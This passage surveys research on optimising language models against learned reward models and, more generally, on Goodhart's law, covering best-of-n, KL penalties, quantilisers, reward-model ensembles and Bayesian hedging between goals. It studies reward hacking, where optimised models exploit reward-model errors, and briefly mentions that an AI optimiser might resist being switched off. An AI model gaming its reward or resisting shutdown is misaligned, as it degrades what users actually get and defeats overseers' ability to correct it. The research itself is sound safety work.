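The result depends on the assumption that easing off makes people much better at noticing harm, and the 10% and 50% are invented. Looking for reasons to stop also takes effort, so someone might do better by working just as hard and spending a fifth of their time looking for such reasons. This would help people who are too busy to notice the evidence, but it may do little for people who are biased because they badly want the project to succeed.

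## Optimising language models against a learned reward

A company that runs a chatbot can't ask people to grade every answer before the chatbot sends it. Instead, it trains a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer, and optimises the chatbot's answers to score well. The score is a proxy for people's preferences. Researchers can vary the strength of the optimisation and directly measure how the damage from a faulty proxy grows.

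### Two ways to use a reward model

To train a reward model, developers collect many pairs of answers and record which answer in each pair people preferred. They usually assume that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A lead of one point then means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

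The simplest way to optimise against the scores is *best-of-n*. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The other way is *reinforcement learning*, which changes the language model itself so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and maximise

average score − β × KL

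where KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. To calculate it, take an answer from the new model, divide its probability under the new model by its probability under the original, and take the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average of this number over the new model's answers, in units called nats. It is zero if the models are identical.

Best-of-n has a simple KL divergence. Let u be the share of the original model's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best of n answers lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the ratio of new to old probability. Its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u, and the average of log u is −1/n, so

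KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 100 this is 4.6 − 1.0, or 3.6 nats. For n = 1,000 it is 5.9.

The formula is accurate when no single answer has a substantial probability. Otherwise it gives an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*. For example, if a model can give only two answers and both are equally likely, the KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the model can't exceed log 2, or about 0.7 nats, however large n is.

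### The rise and fall of true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Human judgements were too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs. They then optimised GPT-3-series language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score. Later researchers have adopted this design with newer models.

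The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score fitted two curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α measures how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β (unrelated to the penalty above) measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gain later. The researchers chose the first curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

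The best-of-n curve is a parabola, like the bettor's growth rate and the fishery's long-run catch. The gain is highest at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. But d grows very slowly with n, so a large mistake in n does limited harm.

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL (nats) | Gain (% of the maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 86 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 92 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 74 |
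| 60,000 | 10.0 | 56 |
| 5 million | 14.4 | 0 |

On the reinforcement learning curve, 61% of the gain remains at twice the best distance. But reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model to achieve the same gain, so this doesn't make it safer. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead of equal KL, they looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

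Larger proxy models gave higher peaks in gold score and slower declines afterwards. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not help. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because its answers started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller model's.

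The KL penalty did no better than stopping training early. It raised the proxy score at a given distance from the original model without raising the gold score. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

If the reward model's errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, they would slow the rise in true reward but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true reward to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which stops being true when optimisation makes them very long. A similar decline occurs in theoretical models where the proxy leaves out some features of the goal.

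Developers can respond by collecting new comparisons on the optimised model's answers and retraining the reward model. If α and β stay the same in every round, k rounds add βd log k to the reinforcement learning curve. Three rounds would then roughly double the gain at the distance that is best for one round. This prediction follows from the formula, but the researchers did not test it.

Measuring against a gold model also leaves out the errors of human judges, who sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. Optimisation can exploit these errors as well as the proxy's.

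### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit that depends on the amount of data. In their model, true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is at most K, and the data contain M comparisons. If a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any given prompt, the average gain is at most

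σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The KL part holds even for a perfect reward model. With K = 3.6 the limit is 2.7σ, and choosing the best of 100 answers by their true rewards comes close, with a gain of 2.5σ. The data part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

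A developer with more data can therefore optimise harder, but only a little. Aouad and colleagues prove that some method comes within a constant factor of the limit. Together, their bounds imply that ten times as many comparisons justify an extra 1.2 to 2.3 nats of optimisation, which means generating about three to ten times as many answers.

They tested the data part with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57%. The first two results are too close to separate the curves. The log M curve fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy, while the √(log M) curve fitted better for the larger proxies when the labels were exact. The evidence is strong that returns to data diminish very quickly,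 but weaker for the exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues approach the limit with a construction in which the proxy is the correct posterior mean of each answer's reward, so true reward never declines. Real reward models only approximate this mean, and they can be badly wrong about unusual answers.

### Quantilisers

A *quantiliser* restricts optimisation without an estimate of the proxy's errors. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as a safer alternative to maximisation when the stated goal leaves out things the operators care about. Her abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash.

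A quantiliser starts from a *trusted distribution* of actions, such as the plans experienced staff would write or the answers the original language model would give. It ranks these actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random using their original relative probabilities.

Let γ(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and c(a) its hidden cost, which may be anything from zero upward. The quantiliser chooses a with probability γ(a)/q if a is in the top fraction and with probability zero if it isn't. (If an action straddles the boundary, only part of its probability counts.) No action is ever more likely than γ(a)/q, so

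expected cost ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution

The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are costly. It is exact in the worst case, when all the costly actions have high scores.

Suppose a delivery firm's staff write plans, and one in 10,000 has a hidden flaw that costs €1 million, an average of €100 per plan. The plans' scores are normally distributed, and each standard deviation of score saves €5,000.

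| Fraction kept (q) | Average saving (€) | Highest possible cost of flaws (€) | Guaranteed net saving (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 200 | 3,800 |
| 10% | 8,800 | 1,000 | 7,800 |
| 5% | 10,300 | 2,000 | 8,300 |
| 1% | 13,300 | 10,000 | 3,300 |
| 0.1% | 16,800 | 100,000 | −83,200 |

The guaranteed saving is highest when the firm keeps about 5%. A firm that always chooses the highest-scoring plan could choose a flawed one every time. But if the flaws are unrelated to the scores, they cost €100 on average at every q, so a firm that keeps 5% instead of 0.1% gives up €6,500 per plan for no benefit.

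The same bound holds for best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q. Best-of-n can choose an action a only if a is among the n draws, which has probability at most nγ(a). Best-of-100 and a quantiliser that keeps the top 1% therefore both multiply the expected cost by at most 100. If scores are normally distributed, the quantiliser's choice is on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100. No rule that multiplies each action's probability by at most 100 can have a higher average score than the quantiliser, because the quantiliser multiplies the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions by the full 100.

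The bound applies to a single choice. If a system makes ten decisions in a row and takes each from the top 10%, a disaster that requires one particular combination of all ten can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. Quantilising over complete ten-step plans keeps the factor at 10, but it requires a trusted distribution of those plans.

### When a KL penalty fails

A limit on KL divergence is weaker than a limit on how much each answer's probability can rise. A new model with a KL divergence of 3.6 nats from the original could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to about 31%. Best-of-100 sampling has the same KL divergence but can't raise that probability above one in 10,000.

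Kwa and colleagues, whose theorem on selection also concerns heavy-tailed errors, show that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t³. A new model could give an answer overrated by more than a million points once in every thousand replies, and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by about 1,000 points or more, but its KL divergence would be only about 0.03 nats. The actual quality of its replies would hardly change, because 99.9% of them would come from the same distribution as before.

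If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty instead keeps raising the true value. Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured therefore probably have another cause, such as errors that depend on the kind of answer. Kwa and colleagues warn that future reward models may have heavy-tailed errors.

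In tasks with many steps, the penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested penalties in several settings, including a simulated pandemic. With penalties on changes in the system's actions, the average true reward in the pandemic (higher is better) rose from about −21 with the weakest penalty to about −12 with stronger ones. A penalty on changes in the situations the system reached raised it to −10.2 at the best setting. Small changes in each action can add up to a very different outcome, which a penalty on actions may miss.

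The better penalty had a sharp threshold. Doubling its coefficient from 0.006 to 0.012 improved the average reward from −58 to −10.6, although results at the lower value varied widely. A coefficient of 0.12 gave the best result, so a developer who set the penalty slightly too low could have done much worse than one who set it ten times higher than needed to pass the threshold.

### Several reward models instead of one

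One way to estimate uncertainty explicitly is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose three reward models give answer A scores of 9, 7 and 2, and answer B scores of 6, 6 and 5. A has the higher average, 6 against 5.7, but B has the higher minimum, 5 against 2. B also scores higher if the developer subtracts a tenth of the variance from each average.

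Ensembles almost always did better than a single reward model in these experiments. With best-of-n, Coste and colleagues saw no decline in true reward when they used the ensemble's minimum score or subtracted the variance of the scores from their average. Using the average alone led to a decline when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the decline, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

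*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives such caution from a full probability distribution over rewards. One of its two routes uses Hansen and Sargent's imaginary opponent, who here distorts the distribution of the reward r and pays θ for each nat of distortion. The resulting score is

−θ log E[exp(−r/θ)]

For a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², the score equals m − s²/(2θ), the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The developer has to choose θ. As θ grows, the score approaches the mean, and as θ approaches zero for an ensemble, the score approaches the minimum.

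An ensemble's disagreement also doesn't reflect the errors its members share. Suppose each score contains a shared error and an individual error, both with variance 0.5. Averaging five models lowers the total variance from 1 to 0.6, but no number of models can lower it below 0.5. If every member overrates long answers by two points, the minimum score is also two points too high, and subtracting the variance between members' scores doesn't help because the shared error doesn't increase it. Selecting the highest combined score then favours answers that all the members overrate.

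Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found such errors in practice. Their ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but did not end it, because sometimes all the members made similar mistakes. Ensembles generalised better when their members differed in their initial training on text than when they differed only in the later training on preferences. This fits the calculation, since members that share more training probably share more errors.

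*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles help, and that results get further from the ideal as the proxy's errors grow and the KL penalty shrinks. It also finds that best-of-n comes close to the highest score possible at a given KL divergence, which agrees with the figures of 2.5σ and 2.7σ for 100 answers.

### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculate how much best-of-n can lose because of the reward model's errors. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the scores on the original model's answers, and let C measure how rare good answers are among them. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall from a good comparison model is at most about

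C/n + ε√n

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term falls with n because a longer search is less likely to miss good answers. The second comes from the factor-n bound, with the squared error as the cost. Selection can raise the mean squared error from ε² to at most nε², so the average error is at most ε√n.

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 at n = 100. At n = 10 and n = 10,000, it is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The best possible method has a shortfall of about ε√C, or 0.03 here. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't always match this shortfall, even with the ideal n.

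Their alternative multiplies the original probability of each answer by

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability thus rises in proportion to its score above λ. Under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. If β is 0.1, the new method makes no answer more than 11 times as likely as before, while the factor under a KL penalty can approach e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The method therefore has a cap like a quantiliser's, and β sets it separately from n. Generating more answers makes the sampling more accurate without making the optimisation stronger.

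The researchers tested both methods on school mathematics problems with four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy for Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with about 8,000 answers per problem.

| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-n | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
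| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Only the first difference is clearly larger than the margins of error. Pessimism helped when the reward model was poor and made little difference when it was good. The comparison favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers chose its best β but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Best-of-n would probably have done better in the first row with a smaller n.

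Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, likewise note that well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the pessimistic method in practice, either in accuracy or in the number of answers it needed. Block also worked on the earlier paper. He and Sriraman question the earlier measure of success. Because people usually only compare answers, the two researchers judge a method by its *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which its answer beats one from the original model. By that standard, best-of-n with the right n is optimal, and the earlier pessimistic method can be arbitrarily worse.

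Best-of-n can still do badly by win rate if n is too large, so Sriraman and Block propose another variant with a guarantee that doesn't weaken as n grows. But a high win rate doesn't rule out rare disasters. A method that gives a slightly better answer 99% of the time and a dangerous one 1% of the time has a win rate of 99%. A developer who worries about rare dangerous answers needs a limit on how much the method can raise any answer's probability, like the quantiliser's.

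Another approach estimates the uncertainty about each answer separately. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a function to recognise answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model, and subtracts a multiple of its output from the score. If the multiple is 1, an answer that scores 9 with an uncertainty of 3 loses to one that scores 8 with an uncertainty of 0.5. The experiments train this function only on school mathematics but also apply it to harder mathematics and general reasoning. This is a demanding test because the function itself might be wrong about unfamiliar answers.

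### Measuring where to stop

Developers can also measure the best stopping point directly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, score a sample of answers with both the proxy and a more reliable judge that is too expensive for everyday use. If r(u) is the average true reward of answers at percentile u of the proxy score, the best n satisfies

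∫ r(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The left-hand side is the rate at which true reward changes with n, so the condition identifies the point where more optimisation stops helping.

Suppose an answer's true reward equals its percentile under the learned reward, written as a fraction, except that the top 5% of answers are worthless. The average true reward of best-of-n is then 0.95ⁿ⁺¹ × n/(n + 1). It rises from 0.45 for a single answer to 0.62 at n = 4, falls below the single-answer value at n = 14 and is 0.07 at n = 50.

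Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 60,000 real answers to one prompt. Within the top 5%, answers with higher proxy scores had lower true rewards. The researchers chose randomly among n answers, giving higher-scoring answers a greater chance, and used the true rewards to tune how strongly to favour high scores. When n was about 50 or more, this gave an average true reward about 10% higher than plain best-of-n. In tests with trained reward models, some proxies were so poor that it was best not to optimise at all.

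They also state a theorem that, for any r(u), true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, which would make the best n easy to find. The theorem holds if r(u) itself changes direction at most once, but not in general. Suppose answers are good only between the 80th and 90th percentiles and in the top 0.01%. The chance of a good answer rises from 10% for a single answer to 27% at n = 6, falls to 1% at n = 50 and reaches 63% at n = 10,000. A developer who tested values only up to 50 would choose n = 6.

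The calibration also applies only to prompts like those in the sample. The best n can differ between prompts, and Huang and colleagues point out that developers may be unable to find it for each one. A single n chosen for the average prompt will be too high for the prompts on which the reward model is least reliable.

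## Putting a probability distribution over the goal

Developers who have a reliable judge can measure when a reward model stops helping. Often they have no such judge, because nobody can write down everything they want. A town council that wants to make its town a good place to live can measure commuting times, but it has no measure of neighbourliness. One proposal is to treat the goal as unknown, assign probabilities to different versions of it and maximise the average. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this would make restraint unnecessary.

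### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several features that people value and a proxy goal that includes only some of them. Each feature has a lowest possible level. Raising any feature uses part of a limited budget, and the proxy rises whenever one of its own features does. They prove that if the optimiser settles at a state that maximises the proxy, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible level.

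The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted feature were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free some of the budget without changing the proxy, and the optimiser could use it to increase a feature that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so the original state could not have been its maximum.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. The true goal is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the budget requires

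2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best state has x and y both equal to about 3.32 and is worth about 6.6. If the proxy is x alone, the optimiser lowers y to zero and raises x to 4.25, giving a state worth 4.25. This is a loss of 1.75 if the starting state was (3, 3), which is worth 6, but a gain of 0.25 if it was (2, 2), which is worth 4, even though beauty disappears in both cases.

The theorem assumes that every feature competes for the same budget. If sleep makes a company's staff more productive, an optimiser that counts only output will still let them sleep, up to the point where more sleep stops raising output. Beyond that point it may sacrifice their sleep, as it may any omitted feature that no longer helps the proxy.

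Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two into the proxy. The total of all four rises, levels off and then falls.

### When an omission does harm

An omitted feature can end up at its floor without anyone being worse off, as the start from (2, 2) shows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or bad. Under this condition, the optimiser eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that the floor of some omitted feature is low enough. In the two-feature example, lowering the floor of y from 0 to −10 lets the optimiser raise x only from 4.25 to 4.32, but the total falls to −5.7.

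Neth thinks this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It doesn't establish that optimising the proxy will do harm when the floors are high. It also excludes every goal for which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail for such goals too. He proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every best state, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. The proxy's optimum is then worse than the best state.
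- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its floor now, and every state in which that feature is at its floor is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they already are.

The two-feature example always satisfies Minimal Balance, but it satisfies Actual Balance only if the starting state is worth more than 4.25. Optimising the same proxy can therefore improve a bad starting state but make a good one worse. Neth gives the example of a university department that counts publications. The department may gain from publishing more papers of slightly less significance, but if the papers become worthless, no number of them makes up for the lost significance.

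Given the theorem, assuming Actual Balance is close to assuming the harm it predicts. The condition is still useful because it shows a decision-maker what to check, namely whether losing one particular unmeasured thing would outweigh everything the proxy could gain. Neither condition indicates how soon the harm will begin.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's advice is to optimise the best proxy available, stop when things start to get worse, and then look for a better proxy. Suppose the optimiser in his example starts from (2, 2) and uses up the spare budget before sacrificing any beauty. It raises x to 4 while y stays at 2, and the total reaches 6. After that, each increase in x lowers y by more than x rises, so the total falls. It is 5.6 when x is 4.1 and 4.9 when x is 4.2, and it ends at 4.25. Someone who stops at the peak gains 2, compared with 0.25 for someone who continues to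 the end.

A short delay would waste most of that gain, since adding the last quarter of a unit of x means losing two units of y. Neth acknowledges that people may not notice the decline in time. They may be unable to tell whether the true goal is getting worse if it depends on things they can't measure, and the effects may arrive late. The decline may also have another cause, such as a natural disaster. If the optimiser is an AI system, it might resist being switched off.

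Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider people who intervene at regular intervals. If the optimiser might waste resources, then under maximin they should switch it off at once, because in the worst case it would destroy a great deal of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy. If it never wastes resources, people can do better by changing the proxy to the features that would benefit most from extra resources. At (4, 2), a little of the budget raises y four times as much as it raises x. Switching the proxy to y therefore moves the world toward the best state, and people should stop the optimiser when x and y are equal.

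Another remedy is to forbid the optimiser from changing anything that the proxy omits. In the example, holding y at 2 also stops x at 4. Neth objects that these remedies require people to measure the features, or at least to keep them constant, when people usually use a proxy because they can't measure the features.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Omitting a feature is only one way for a proxy to fail. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law:

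- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, which leads to the optimiser's curse.
- *Extremal*: optimisation leads to conditions in which the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, an instrument may underestimate wind speeds above the limit that its makers designed it for.
- *Causal*: the decision-maker's own action breaks the relationship. Someone who chooses a site for its wind and then fills it with windmills will slow the wind.
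- *Adversarial*: other people respond to the proxy for their own ends. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

The variants often occur together. Neth's example is mainly extremal, because x is a good guide to the total while there is budget to spare and a bad one afterwards. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, instead classify cases by their result. Under the weak form of the law, optimising the proxy further does not help the goal, and under the strong form it does harm.

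### Armstrong's case for explicit uncertainty

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that these failures come mostly from leaving out things the decision-maker already knows. In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), he starts with a case where uncertainty about the goal doesn't change the optimiser's choice. Let the true goal be U = V + W, where V is the proxy and W is an unknown error. If every possible error is as likely as its opposite, W averages zero for every action, so the action with the highest expected U is still the one with the highest V.

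People who worry about Goodhart's law believe, more specifically, that maximising the proxy too far does harm. In Armstrong's example, a nail factory's true goal is the number of usable nails, but its proxy counts straight pieces of metal. If the error had the opposite sign, the true goal would be twice the number of metal pieces, minus the number of nails, which nobody would want. Ruling out such goals makes the uncertainty lopsided, and the optimiser should then change its plan.

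Suppose a plan can have any intensity x from 0 to 10. The true goal is the proxy's score, x, plus an error that is equally likely to be +0.2x² or −0.2x². The errors cancel on average, so the optimiser chooses 10. If it learns that an intensity of 10 would be worse than doing nothing, it can infer that the error is negative, because only 10 − 20 is below zero. The true goal is then x − 0.2x², which is highest at an intensity of 2.5.

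The example works because one unknown sign determines the errors of all the plans. As a reader of the post pointed out, if the errors are unrelated, learning that one plan is bad gives little information about the others. An optimiser that had to avoid an intensity of 10 would choose 9.9.

Another reader doubted that knowing about Goodhart's law is enough to decide when to stop. In his example, the true goal is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and x and y together can't exceed 20. Starting from x = 2 and y = 10, raising x to 10 increases the goal from 22 to 30. Raising it to 20 leaves nothing for y and lowers the goal to 20. If x and y had already added up to 20 at the start, even the first increase in x would have lowered the goal, and if there were no limit, x could rise forever. The decision-maker needs to know how much of the limit is left, which can't be worked out from Goodhart's law alone.

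### Hedging between possible goals

Armstrong's earlier post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) gives an example with more knowledge about the goal. An AI system has a budget of 1,000 to divide among 1,005 features. It is told that people value five specific features and 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. Investing z in a feature raises it from zero to √z, so returns diminish.

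A system given only the five known features invests 200 in each, which raises each to about 14, and nothing in the rest. The 105 features that people value then total 71. A system that maximises the expected total raises the five known features to 8.2 each and all the others to 0.8 each, for a total of 122. It spreads its investment because returns diminish. If each unit invested always raised a feature by one unit, the system would put everything into the five known features, since there is only a one-in-ten chance that people value any other feature.

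The probabilities don't have to be accurate. The table gives the total for systems that are wrong about how many of the 1,000 uncertain features people value.

| Number the system believes people value | Total of the 105 valued features |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 |
| 10 | 84 |
| 50 | 115 |
| 100 (correct) | 122 |
| 200 | 118 |
| 1,000 | 105 |

Being wrong by a factor of two loses at most 6%. As with the traveller's slack, allowing for too much uncertainty does less damage here than allowing for too little.

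Armstrong then makes the goal more fragile by defining it as the lowest of the 105 valued features, so that neglecting any one of them makes the whole score low. A system that maximises the expected value of this goal raises all 1,005 features to the same level, just under 1. He also considers a version in which some of the uncertain features take far more resources to raise. When there are few of these, the system mostly neglects them, which works only if people value none of them. When there are 40, the chance of that is only about 1.4%, and the system raises them along with the rest.

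This cautious behaviour comes from ordinary expected utility, but it requires a complete list of features. Hedging is worthwhile because the goal is fragile, but that fragility also means that if people value a feature missing from the list, that feature stays at zero and so does the goal, however carefully the system balances the others. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong accepts that Goodhart's law will always be a problem if the list lacks some key variable, and he hopes that AI systems can learn to add variables as their knowledge grows.

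### Can the probabilities replace maximin?

The same post compares a probability-weighted mixture of goals with maximin applied to goals, a rule that maximises the lowest score across the possible goals. Armstrong argues that anyone who prefers maximin must have a reason to expect the mixture to go wrong. They can then estimate how bad that problem would be and include that estimate in the mixture, which also lets them weigh the problem against other gains.

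Suppose exactly one of 1,000 features is essential, each is equally likely to be the one, and everything is worthless if the essential feature falls below zero. Letting one feature fall below zero then loses 0.1% of the expected value. An agent maximising expected value over the mixture would accept this loss for a gain of slightly more than 0.1%, but a maximin agent would not accept it for any gain, however large. A maximin agent can also be reckless, because if one feature is already negative and determines the lowest score, the agent will sacrifice almost any amount of the others for a tiny chance of raising it.

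Armstrong says he hasn't fully proved his argument. He adds that, in practice, people who try to account for every trade-off may outsmart themselves, and a crude minimum might then be safer. He would like to include this risk in the mixture, but he isn't sure anyone could write a program that corrects for people's bias in judging their own biases.

### Demski's replies

Abram Demski, who also works on AI safety theory, once thought that Bayesian reasoning solved at least the regressional variant. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this variant the easiest to beat and recommends Bayesian reasoning as the remedy. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Demski withdrew the claim and replied to Armstrong.

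He starts from the idea that a weighted average of imperfect goals is itself an imperfect goal. The average may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimisation than any of the individual goals, but he sees no reason why it should withstand an unlimited amount.

Demski also argues that optimising the mixture can sacrifice the true goal even when the mixture includes it. Suppose ten goals are equally likely and each scores plans from 0 to 1. One plan scores 1 on nine of the goals and 0 on the tenth, for an average of 0.9. Another scores 0.85 on all ten. The optimiser chooses the first plan, which scores 0 on the true goal if that is the tenth. In the worst case, a goal needs a weight above one half to guarantee that the optimiser takes it into account. Demski adds that the real situation is probably better than this, because goals that seem plausible tend to agree with one another.

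Armstrong answered in the comments that this worst case assumes roughly linear goals. If losing something essential is a disaster, the tenth goal should give the first plan a large negative score instead of 0. In the example, any score below −0.5 makes the optimiser choose the second plan. Demski agreed that the answer depends on further assumptions of this kind, but he wasn't sure he wanted to assume anything about how the goals use resources.

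A more basic problem is that the true goal may not be in the mixture. Many guarantees for Bayesian learning require *realisability*, which means that one of the hypotheses is correct. Without it, beliefs may never converge. Demski therefore puts more trust in *calibration*, which means that a forecaster has no systematic error left to correct. A calibrated forecaster can't keep accepting estimates that have repeatedly turned out too high. But calibration comes from experience, so it offers little protection against kinds of extreme options that the forecaster has rarely seen.

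Armstrong agreed that his approach needs realisability and said he gets it by construction. He defines the correct goal as the output of a stated process that interprets evidence about people's preferences, so the set of possible goals contains it by definition. He added that the process doesn't have to foresee every problem, as long as it would recognise each one as a problem when it arose. Demski replied that people don't exactly have a utility function, and he expected methods that don't assume realisability to be more robust. Even if the process's output is correct by definition, people might not endorse it.

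Demski's last objection is about opponents. A reader of Armstrong's 2021 post gives the example of a vehicle crossing ground that an enemy has mined. Suppose there are ten roads and one mine. If the driver thinks every road is equally dangerous and always takes the shortest, the enemy will mine that one. A driver who chooses at random hits the mine one time in ten. Demski thinks a solution to Goodhart's law should explain why randomising helps. He points to quantilisers, which can safely optimise harder when the operator is more certain of the goal.

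This objection to expected utility is weaker than it seems, because maximising expected utility can itself favour randomising. A driver who knows that the enemy will respond to any fixed habit can compare whole strategies, including random ones, and will find that a random one has the highest expected utility. Randomising has no advantage only when the driver's model treats the mine's position as independent of the driver's strategy, and that model is wrong about the enemy.

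For the causal variant, another commenter defended combining several measures. Suppose a school can either drill pupils for one of three tests, which raises their scores on that test alone by 10 points, or teach them the subject, which raises their scores on all three by 4 points each. Drilling produces the larger gain on the drilled test, but teaching raises the average of the three by 4 points, compared with 3.3 for drilling. As with an ensemble of reward models, averaging doesn't help if one trick raises all the scores.

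### Correct beliefs and estimated ones

A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, looked for the point at which the two arguments separate. *AISC team report* (2023) starts from the Bayesian remedy for the optimiser's curse. Let V(a) be the true value of action a, and let U be the scores that the decision-maker observes. The posterior mean is

f(u, a) = E[V(a) | U = u]

The decision-maker chooses the action a* for which this is highest. Then

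E[f(U, a*)] = E[V(a*)]

so the forecast for the chosen action is right on average. The proof is that any given scores u also fix the choice of a*, and f(u, a*) is by definition the average true value of that action given u. Forecast and value are therefore equal on average for every u, and so over all of them. The chosen action can still turn out badly, but no other choice had a higher expected value given what the decision-maker knew.

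The proof requires the decision-maker to have the correct probability distribution. In practice people have only an estimate of it, and they maximise a posterior mean calculated from that estimate. This mean is a proxy for the correct one, and maximising it tends to select actions whose value it overstates. One could add a second distribution over possible errors in the first, but it would also be an estimate. The team thinks that the first level of Bayesian reasoning probably reduces the problem and that further levels don't help, since the first distribution should already contain everything the decision-maker knows.

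Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores have errors with a standard deviation of 2, but the decision-maker believes it is 1 and so halves each score when it should divide it by five. With 100 options, the highest-scoring one has on average a score of 5.6, a forecast of 2.8 and a true value of 1.1. Even this incorrect shrinkage cuts the average disappointment (prediction minus true value) from 4.5 to 1.7. The disappointment still grows as more options are searched, reaching 2.2 with 1,000 options.

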